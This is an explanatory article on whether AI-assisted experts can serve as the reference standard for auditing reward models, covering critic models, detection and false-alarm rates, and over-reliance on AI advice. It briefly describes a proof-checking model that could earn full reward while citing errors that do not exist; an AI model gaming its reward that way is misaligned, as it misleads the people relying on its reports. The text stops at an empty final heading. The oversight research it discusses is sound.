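# Whether AI-assisted experts can serve as the reference standard for reward models

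## Reward models, reference standards and experts who work with AI

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system in place of a human judge. Developers use the scores to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to pick the best of several candidate answers. People could score the outputs for both purposes, but this would be slow and expensive. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, treat the reward model as a cheap approximation of expensive human feedback.

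A reward model approximates human judgment and can be wrong, so developers check it against labels they trust more, called the reference standard. These labels traditionally came from people working without AI, but a growing share come from AI-assisted experts, who see an AI system's comments, evidence or verdict while they judge. The question is whether these experts' labels can still serve as a check on AI, especially when the assistant and the reward model are similar.

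### How a reward model learns, and how auditors score it

The raw material is a comparison: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give the usual training objective. Write R(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

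where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, σ of the difference is the probability that a judge picks y_c. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Only differences matter: add 100 to every score and nothing changes. For that reason the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training, along with its calibration and its effect on the model it trains, and warns against reading the raw score as a measure of worth.

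The audit itself is a count. Auditors take a fresh set D of labelled pairs and compute the share in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the reference standard favours:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[R(x,y_c) > R(x,y_r)\big]$$

A reward model's accuracy is the share of response pairs in which it prefers the response labelled as better, so random guessing scores 50%. *RightDiff* (2026) still reports accuracy on RewardBench, an early public test with nearly 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Even when every label is right, a good score has limits. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that high accuracy is necessary for successful RLHF but does not guarantee it. Accuracy also doesn't show where the labels come from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the label sources for a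 number of benchmarks, including majority votes, single annotators, checkable answers, social media upvotes and, in one case, collaboration between people and AI.

A programming task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows why the source matters. The user wants a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. Suppose there are two answers. Answer A has tidy formatting and helpful comments, and it tests whether the file's full path begins with the text "/safedir". Answer B is terse, and it resolves any links before comparing the path folder by folder. A looks better, but the path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" also begins with "/safedir", so A will open that file even though it is in a different folder, while B will refuse it.

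A reward model can score a longer wrong answer above a correct one. Liu and colleagues used one reward model to score three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct sentence got 4.48. A copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the "hard" portion of their benchmark as the pairs where length and formatting point away from the correct answer. On such pairs, a leading reward model of 2024 was right 46.6% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

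What the auditor records then depends on the expert:

| Reward model scores higher | Reference label | Auditor records | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flawed) | A | Agreement | Both are wrong |
| A (flawed) | B | Disagreement | The reward model is wrong |
| B (sound) | A | Disagreement | The reference is wrong |
| B (sound) | B | Agreement | Both are right |

An expert who reads quickly and works alone may well choose A, and the audit then counts the reward model's mistake as correct. If an AI assistant comments that the prefix test is unsafe, the same expert can try a path like the one above, see the file open, and change the label to B. The audit then correctly marks the reward model wrong. But the assistant may miss the flaw too, and an expert who takes the lack of comment as reassurance will still choose A. The assistant may also object to something harmless in B and persuade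 the expert to change a correct label. The troublesome case is the first row of the table, a shared error, in which the reward model and the reference are wrong in the same way and the final score counts the item as correct.

### Why experts need help, and what help looks like

The reviewers in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, which even someone who writes Python every day may never have used, and then to the difficulty of some bugs.

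In medicine the shortfall can be larger. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked a clinician to sort sound AI-written solutions from flawed ones and name the flaws. The solutions answered medical exam questions chosen to be difficult for models. The clinician's F1 for sorting (a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge rejects sound work or passes flawed work) was 0.548, against 0.937 for the best model. The clinician named the actual error 34% of the time and the best model 80%. This was one person, and the answer key drew on several clinicians, so a panel might have done much better. On surgical questions in the same collection, a majority vote of three clinicians scored 0.940 and the best model 0.936. The weaker result is still relevant to reward models because most labelling budgets pay for experts who work alone.

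Shah and colleagues add that raters who are tired, or who cannot follow the content, may fall back on the rule that longer is better. The same shortcut causes errors in reward models.

One form of help is a critic, a model that writes comments pointing out flaws in another model's output, such as CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people with a critic reported about 50% more flaws in summaries. They also stated the assumption behind the approach, which is that judging the help is easier than judging the answer. This seems right for the file-opening function, because the hard part is thinking of a suspicious path unprompted, and testing it takes a minute once somebody has suggested it.

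Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checking assistant and could show people each part of its output separately: search results, word-for-word quotations from web pages, reasoning about each claim, a verdict, and a confidence figure. They calculated the confidence figure by running the model 50 times, discarding malformed runs, and taking the share of the rest that agreed with the majority verdict. In one condition, people saw two complete cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This is a short form of debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies debate directly to reward labels, with a weaker judge ruling on a stronger model's answers.

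These forms of assistance leave different amounts of the judging to the person. A quotation from a web page exists independently of the assistant's judgment, although the assistant chose which quotation to show, whereas a verdict is entirely the assistant's own. Sometimes the assistant may be able to give only a verdict, which leaves the expert nothing to check. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system may act on statistical patterns that have no short explanation in words.

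### Sandwiching, and the missing top slice

In early research on assisted judges, the experts did not work with the assistant. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first, simplified trial of it. The design uses a model that knows more about some task than one group of people and less than another. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using any technique they like, but without input from the experts or the experts' existing writings. The experts only grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. The long-run hope was to find a technique reliable enough to use where no expert exists to grade the result.

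In the trial, participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. On 100 questions each from a test of specialised exam questions and a timed reading comprehension test, assisted participants beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Each test had only five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person outscored the model unaided, while the trial called for people who did worse than the model.

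Later results have been less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which more elaborate kinds of help gave no overall advantage over letting people consult a strong model. The design is still in use, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software planning, where users without development expertise direct a model and the goal is expert-level supervision.

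Sandwiching requires experts who are more capable than the model, and the clinician in the study by Recchia and colleagues suggests that such people are becoming scarce. Giving the experts AI assistance too is the obvious remedy, but it can hide the model's errors, because the experts' value as a reference comes from having knowledge independent of the model. Suppose the model gives persuasive wrong answers to 10 out of 100 questions, and the assisted non-experts accept all ten. If experts working alone reject them, the experiment shows a gap of ten points. If the experts consult the same model and accept the same ten answers, the gap disappears even though the non-experts are no better than before, and the researchers could not tell this from the data.

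### What makes a reference standard good

Medical researchers have long dealt with imperfect standards. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was a clinician's reading of the same image the software had processed, and in one more the source could not be established. Accuracy against such a label measures only agreement with that clinician, who may be unable to see the disease in the image. Compared with tissue samples, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the disease. CLAIM, a reporting guideline for AI in medical imaging, replaced the phrase "ground truth" with "reference standard" in 2024 because an assigned label may itself be uncertain. The term "gold standard" has the same fault, and *ProMedical*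 (2026) uses it for labels that a senior colleague decides when physicians disagree.

Alkhattab and Bokhary separate three properties that are often confused. Independence means that whoever set the reference had no access to the data under test. Accuracy is how close the reference comes to the truth. Construct validity means that the label measures what the claim is about. A standard can have one of these and lack another. A three-dimensional scan, read by someone who has not seen the X-ray, is independent of it but still misses about one case in ten. A reading of the X-ray itself is not independent, but it is a good standard for software that claims only to find what an X-ray shows.

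For a reward model, independence means that the expert chose the label without access to the model's scores or anything derived from them. The safest way to ensure this is a blind label, which the expert gives before or without any AI assistance. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes a standard of this type, which took a lot of physicians' time. Nine physicians each rated 1,000 items, with five answers per item, without discussing them. If the first ratings produced no majority for an answer, a tenth physician rated the item separately.

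*MedPRMBench* (2026), a test for reward models that score medical reasoning step by step, used AI-assisted physicians to set its reference labels. The physicians received a chain of reasoning, a corrupted copy, and a system's proposed labels for the faulty steps, which they then corrected. On a shared sample, pairs of physicians working separately agreed on 84.71% of 5,763 steps. Because both members of each pair saw the same proposed labels, their agreement doesn't show how either would have labeled the steps without them.

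Independence is also a matter of degree. Diagnosticians call it incorporation bias when the reward model's own output feeds into the label. Using a critic from an unrelated developer is a much milder case. The arrangement McAleese and colleagues used falls between the two, because the critic, ChatGPT and the reward models all started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights).

Labels can easily lose construct validity without anyone noticing. Some experts asked which of the two file-opening functions they would rather receive will sensibly prefer the one with comments. Their labels then measure readability, though auditors may report them as measures of correctness. A critic that lists only faults could also change what the labels measure, from which answer is better overall to which has fewer listed faults.

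Assistance may therefore make the expert's labels more accurate but less independent. Labels that are more accurate overall may still not be a better reference standard, because the remaining mistakes may be ones the reward model also makes.

### Matters of fact and matters of preference

So far, the right answer has not depended on what the experts think. Anyone can run function A on the awkward path and see it open the wrong file. Many labels can't be checked this way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference data are not ground truth in the way that answers in a mathematical dataset are, since two reasonable annotators may disagree. It adds that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer, but that is a mistake rather than a reasonable disagreement.

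In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians tagged whether clinical choices promote, violate or don't affect certain values. Their tags matched the benchmark's existing ones 70% of the time, even though the physicians had helped build or approve the benchmark. Most mismatches were mild, with one of the two tags being "neutral", but in 17% of them one tag was "promotes" and the other "violates". *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) scores reward models by how often they prefer the AI-generated hypothesis that a scientist rated higher. The weakest of five candidate models settled at about 58.5%. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to the model's error and how much to the individual scientist's taste.

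Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions of preference, because the label is meant to record their preferences. The expert's own view is therefore partly the standard. If a critic changes an expert's mind about the file-opening function, a test can show whether the new label is more accurate. But an assistant that changes a physician's mind about how much weight a patient's independence deserves also changes the standard. This may be an improvement, if the assistant supplied a consideration the physician had overlooked and would endorse on reflection, or it may be mere persuasion, and no outside test can distinguish the two.

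Most hard comparisons contain both kinds of question. A doctor choosing between two treatment plans judges whether the dose is safe and how much the patient's wish to stay at home should count. If the auditor collects a single label for the pair, they cannot tell which of those judgements the assistant influenced.

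## What a critique model adds to a reviewer's findings and to the false alarms

A critique model is convenient to study because people can check each of its comments separately. Two rates describe its effect on an expert's labels. The detection rate is the share of real flaws that the expert reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the expert marks as flawed. A critique model tends to raise both. Whether the labels improve depends on how much each rate rises and on what share of the outputs are flawed.

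### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT dates from 2024, and much stronger critics now exist, but McAleese and colleagues described its training and its effect on reviewers in unusual detail.

To train a critic, developers need flawed answers and a record of what is wrong with them. Contractors supplied both by inserting a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then describing the bug as though they had just caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to run an existing critic on the altered code and confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both them and the critics to find.

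Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique on seven-point scales for whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that this reward model scored highly.

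Inserting bugs is laborious, but it makes the ratings more consistent. Contractors comparing two critiques of ordinary faulty code often disagreed about which was better, and they agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without code with inserted bugs did far worse. But the bugs people insert differ from the mistakes models make, and after reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

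The last step is a search. The software forces the critic to start by quoting a passage of the code, samples four ways of continuing, keeps the two that the reward model scores best, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 resulting critiques it picks the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of quoted passages, each with a comment attached, and λ is a length bonus that the researchers choose. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 3.0 and one with five comments scores 2.1. With λ at 0.2 the short critique wins, by 3.4 to 3.1. With λ at 0.4 the long one wins, by 4.1 to 3.8. The standard version of CriticGPT used a middling bonus and made about four comments per answer.

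### Why longer critiques find more and invent more

McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The number of comments explains part of this. If every comment has an independent 10% chance of describing a problem that doesn't exist, a critique with two comments contains at least one invented problem 19% of the time, and a critique with six comments does so 47% of the time. The later comments are probably also worse than the early ones, because a critic that must list six problems has to include doubtful ones that it could leave out of a list of two. A few of those doubtful problems turn out to be real.

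Training can also encourage a critique model to invent errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that checks mathematical proofs and is rewarded for predicting an expert's score. On a flawed proof, the checker could predict the right low score, cite nonexistent errors, and still receive the full reward. The developers therefore trained another model to test whether the cited errors existed and justified the score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found the same weakness in reward models that write a critique before choosing between two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro paired a correct choice with a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and one small open model 44%. The researchers counted a critique as flawed when it differed too much from a human's, so some of these critiques may have made valid points that the human left out.

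A critique can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and bad reasons are hard to spot when the verdict is right. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that correctly classified a program as working or broken but misdescribed what was wrong. Experts named the actual problem with the argument 26% of the time, and the best model did so 40% of the time.

A better critic can catch more defects while raising fewer false alarms, so the trade-off between the two is not fixed. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that look for defects in software interfaces. Anthropic's Opus model filed 383 reports in a simple set-up and 237 inside the coding tool Claude Code, but the 237 reports covered more of the real defects and a smaller share of them were mistaken. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that GPT-5 caught more critical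 issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole code repository and run the code.

For any given critic, though, somebody has to decide how sure it must be before a comment reaches the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for this. Let p be the probability that a comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if

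$$pS - V - (1-p)F > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

If catching a real flaw saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, a comment is worth showing when it is at least 21% likely to be right. If checking takes half an hour, the threshold rises to 57%. OpenAI accepted a lower detection rate in the review tool its engineers use, because people stop reading comments from a tool that is often wrong. For the automated checks used in training, OpenAI considers over-sensitivity acceptable. A reference standard needs a different balance from either, because in a simple audit a missed flaw and a false alarm each produce one wrong label.

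### What reviewers did with the critiques

In the early work by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked unaided, and others saw eight model-written criticisms, each with a score for how helpful it was likely to be. These reviewers could click a button to copy a criticism into their own list, and they edited only 15% of the ones they copied. Assisted reviewers criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unassisted reviewers. With help, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

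The researchers recognised that these figures alone don't show whether a reviewer is more observant or more gullible, so they had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and asked the writers to check the reviewers' findings. Assisted reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted reviewers. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers.

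The share of criticisms that were invalid barely rose with help, but their number rose more because assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms overall. They made 0.96 valid criticisms per summary, compared with 0.62 without help. Combining these numbers with the shares gives about 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.23 without, an increase of roughly 70%. Every summary in this check had a flaw, so the result doesn't show how often assisted reviewers would judge a sound one to be flawed.

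Contractors in the CriticGPT study either wrote a critique from scratch or started from one by CriticGPT. Those who started from the model's critique commonly kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Other contractors, who didn't know where each critique came from, then compared critiques of naturally occurring bugs, which were bugs in ChatGPT's answers that an earlier reviewer had caught. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unaided people's in 63% of cases, and preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to unaided people's in 60%. On inserted bugs, which were harder for people to find, they preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time.

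Assisted reviewers wrote more comprehensive critiques than unassisted ones, but no more comprehensive than the critic's alone. They also reported more nitpicks and invented bugs than unassisted reviewers, but fewer than the critic. The reviewers seem to have mainly filtered the critic's comments, removing some false ones and rarely adding something it had missed. This filtering is useful because, at a given level of comprehensiveness, reviewers working with the critic made fewer spurious claims than the critic alone did at any setting. However, false alarms were measured less reliably than detection. Raters agreed well on whether a critique mentioned a bug already described to them, but less well on whether it contained a nitpick.

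An audit of a reward model usually requires an expert's choice between two responses rather than a comprehensive critique. McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques improve such choices. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, with a critique of each solution. In each pair, one solution passed the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code, and the critiques did not significantly improve their choices. This result is weak evidence about current critics because the conditions were harsh and the critic was an early version without the search step. Saunders and colleagues had also started with a comparison task, but switched to flaw-finding because comparisons were harder to work with.

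*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result for flaw-finding itself. In its experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed short programs containing inserted problems, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. On average, they kept 89% of the issues in the GPT-4 review, and their final reviews listed more issues than reviews written from scratch. But the median reviewer found 50% of the inserted problems either way. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the inserted problems on average, and the developers found few of the rest because they looked mostly at the lines GPT-4 had pointed to. (The experiments on over-reliance examine this habit more directly by testing what reviewers do when the advice is wrong.) Two outside developers judged the issues beyond the inserted ones to be less serious. With 24 reviews in each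 condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, the results show that reviewers can list more issues without finding more of the important ones.

### The "flawless" answers that reviewers marked down

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one reviewer had already rated "flawless". Whenever the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, that reviewer said the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

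Some of the 18-percentage-point difference probably comes from flaws that the critic revealed. But a critique can also persuade a reviewer to mark down a sound answer, and the 24% includes both kinds of case.

The two percentages also describe different sets of answers, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged and the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 "flawless" answers are bad enough for any second reader to mark them down. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, reviewers will lower the rating of 24% of the flagged answers whether or not they read the critiques. The critic would then have helped choose which answers to look at again, but added nothing to the reviewers' judgement.

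A better experiment would randomly assign the flagged answers to reviewers who see the critique and reviewers who don't, so that the selection of answers could not explain any remaining gap. Someone other than these reviewers would then have to determine which answers were flawed, to show whether the critique helped reviewers find real flaws or persuaded them of false ones. For the other 76% of flagged answers, the critique did not lead reviewers to lower the rating substantially. Some of those objections may have been true but minor, and others false.

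### How accurate recent critics are

Researchers now usually report a critic's precision, the share of its reported flaws that are real, alongside its detection rate. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in published AI research, such as wrong formulas. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported in a sample of 60 papers, a precision of 83%. The checker also found 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers. The experts could see the checker's objections when they judged them, so the precision figure itself depends on AI-assisted labels.

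*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) reports the largest comparison with human experts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 82–86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the human reviewer they rated highest on each paper and 79% for the one they rated lowest. On average, they considered the correct AI criticisms more significant than the human ones. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised problems that no human reviewer had, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. However, Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, and a longer list might have been less accurate. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, so the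 measured rate of false alarms depends somewhat on the rater.

Precision can be much lower in other fields. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), trained annotators checked 428 problems that AI judges had reported in software design diagrams. They found that 64% of the best model's reports were correct, compared with about a third for the other two models. Changing the prompt raised average precision from 27% to 49%. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect legal citations that don't support the accompanying claim. On the hardest examples, where the citation named the right case but the wrong passage, no model combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

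Some tests measure only detection. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, created by deleting information from the paper. Litvak did not count false positives, and pooling the systems' findings also pools their false alarms. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) measured both detection and precision for people who inspect software for usability problems. The inspectors alone found 57% of the problems with a precision of 92%. Adding Gemini's findings to theirs raised detection to 84%, and the reported scores imply that precision fell only to about 88%. The inspectors did not see Gemini's list, so the gain came from combining two separate sets of findings.

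In the most recent measurements, many apparent false alarms came from errors in the reference labels. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) had six recent models judge short Python and Java programs under different instructions. The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain the problem, and 16.0% when they had to explain it and propose a fix. They missed about 1% of the buggy programs under each instruction.

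Farrag then examined the "correct" programs that the models had rejected and found that many were defective. A model had identified 29 of the 39 newly confirmed defects. With corrected labels, the false-rejection rate was 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the search concentrated on programs the models had rejected. Not all critics do this well. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a test of twelve current models on hardware code, in which the models rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct designs.

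### When finding more flaws gives worse labels

An invented example shows how the two rates combine. An expert must label 1,000 answers as sound or flawed. Working alone, the expert detects 50% of the flawed answers and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. With a critic, the expert detects 80% and wrongly flags 8%. The number of wrong labels depends on how many answers are flawed:

| Flawed answers in 1,000 | Expert | Flaws missed | Sound answers flagged | Wrong labels |
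|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Alone | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 100 | Assisted | 20 | 72 | 92 |
| 400 | Alone | 200 | 12 | 212 |
| 400 | Assisted | 80 | 48 | 128 |

Finding more flaws does not always make an expert's labels more accurate. When 10% of the answers are flawed, the assisted expert finds 30 more flaws but gives 24 more wrong labels overall, because sound answers outnumber flawed ones nine to one and the added false alarms exceed the added flaws found. When 40% are flawed, the assisted expert gives 84 fewer wrong labels.

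The point where the two experts are equally good follows from the same quantities. Let π be the share of answers that are flawed, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of wrong labels is

$$\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)f$$

Assistance reduces it when the additional flaws found outnumber the additional false alarms:

$$\pi\,(d_{\text{assisted}} - d_{\text{alone}}) > (1-\pi)\,(f_{\text{assisted}} - f_{\text{alone}})$$

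Here the detection rate rises by 0.30 and the false-alarm rate by 0.06, so the condition becomes π/(1 − π) > 0.06/0.30, or more than one flawed answer for every five sound ones. At the break-even point of one flawed answer in six, both experts get 100 of every 1,000 labels wrong.

The calculation gives every wrong label the same weight, but auditors who care more about missed flaws can weight those more heavily. With 10% of the answers flawed, the assisted expert does better than the unassisted one once a missed flaw counts more than 1.8 times as much as a false alarm. That extra weight might be reasonable for dangerous code. It is harder to justify when the aim is an accurate score for the reward model, since a wrong label in either direction counts as an error in that score.

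Saunders and colleagues measured a gain in detection of 18 percentage points. By the same formula, if one summary in ten were flawed, that gain would improve the labels only if the false-alarm rate on sound summaries rose by less than two points. Neither they nor McAleese and colleagues report how the false-alarm rate on sound material changed, because both teams checked for false claims on material that contained known flaws. With Farrag's models, asking for an explanation and a fix lowered the share of missed bugs by only about 0.2 points and raised false rejections by 2.2, so the longer review would give better verdicts only if roughly nine in ten programs were buggy. The longer review does give a person something to check, and when the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their proposed fixes passed its tests.

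An auditor can easily misjudge whether the share of flawed responses is above the break-even point. Many reward-model benchmarks pair a sound response with a flawed one, so half the responses are flawed and a sensitive critic looks good. In most pairs drawn from a deployed model, both responses may be sound, and then a critic's baseless objection to one of them can decide the label. The share of flawed responses also falls as developers improve the model. A critic that helped experts label the output of an early version could make their labels worse on a later one, unless its false alarms also become rarer or the remaining flaws are so subtle that experts working alone find hardly any.

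## When reviewers follow wrong advice from the assistant

The assistant's errors affect the labels only through the expert. If the assistant raises a baseless objection or misses a flaw, the label is unharmed as long as the expert checks and rejects the objection or finds the flaw anyway. Over-reliance means that the expert follows the assistant when it is wrong and gives a worse label than they would have given without help.

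### How advice gets into a label

Several biases known to psychologists can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. A reviewer who starts from the assistant's score of six out of seven, for example, tends to adjust it too little. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to neglect information against it. Confirmation bias affects how reviewers check an answer. A reviewer who already half believes that a function is safe notices the facts that support this belief and gives less weight to those that don't.

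An expert can also have a good reason to follow advice that turns out to be wrong, because the assistant is usually right. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines cognitive deference as giving an AI recommendation more weight than one's own assessment, and says it can be justified if the advice is good and the person has sound reasons for accepting it. Suppose an expert picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, an assistant does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 1,000 pairs they will disagree 300 times, and the assistant will be right in 225 of those cases. An expert who knows these odds and has nothing else to go on should choose the assistant's answer whenever they disagree.

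Wrong labels then fall from 250 to 100, but all 100 are the assistant's mistakes, and the expert working alone would have got 75 of them right. This is a sensible way to produce accurate labels, but because the labels are now the assistant's, they are useless for checking the assistant or a reward model that makes the same mistakes.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives the usual terms for two kinds of mistake: an error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the aid did not flag. An expert can test a false claim, but has to look unprompted for a problem the aid never mentioned. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. This fits what Tufano and colleagues found in their study, where developers looked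 mostly at the lines GPT-4 had pointed to.

### What Google DeepMind's raters did with different displays

Jain and colleagues tested their fact-checking assistant on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and their majority vote served as the answer key. The AI matched the key 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who weren't selected for fact-checking skill, matched it 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

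The AI did much worse when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those 280 to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had gathered. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the assisted round was open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

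No person ever checks most of the mistakes in these combined labels, which makes them weaker as a reference standard in a way the overall accuracy doesn't show. The AI alone labels 1,638 of the 1,918 sentences. Based on the reported figures, about 125 of those labels are wrong, which is roughly three quarters of all the mistakes in the final set.

To find out which kind of help works best, the researchers split participants into ten groups of about 70 and varied what each group saw. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, three of the groups compare as follows:

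| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues report it as a statistically significant fall.)

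Reasoning with verdicts helped reviewers most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quotations without a verdict helped less but did no measurable harm. The evidence is stronger for a difference in reliance than for a difference in overall accuracy, because the gap between 73.3% and 69.8% could be due to chance.

People also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with a confidence figure. When they saw only the verdict, their accuracy fell on questions the AI got wrong, but the drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Debate, which showed people a full case for each side, didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong. Participants may have ignored the debate, as it had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the developers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

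People over-relied on the AI even though the display warned them in several places that it could be misleading. In a separate test, participants could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than people without help when the AI was wrong.

To explain why the quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong, Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may sometimes have found a useful page and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. People who saw only the page could draw the right one. If so, the result depends on the assistant finding sound evidence, and it might not hold for an assistant that picked quotations to support a mistaken view.

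In a later round, the participants had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. On the low-confidence sentences, people working alone scored 74.1%, while those who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence figures, scored 70.0%. The AI's advice made the practised raters worse even though they were much better than the AI on these sentences. This matters for experts, who are probably more like the practised raters than the beginners.

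### Why more research didn't correct the wrong answers

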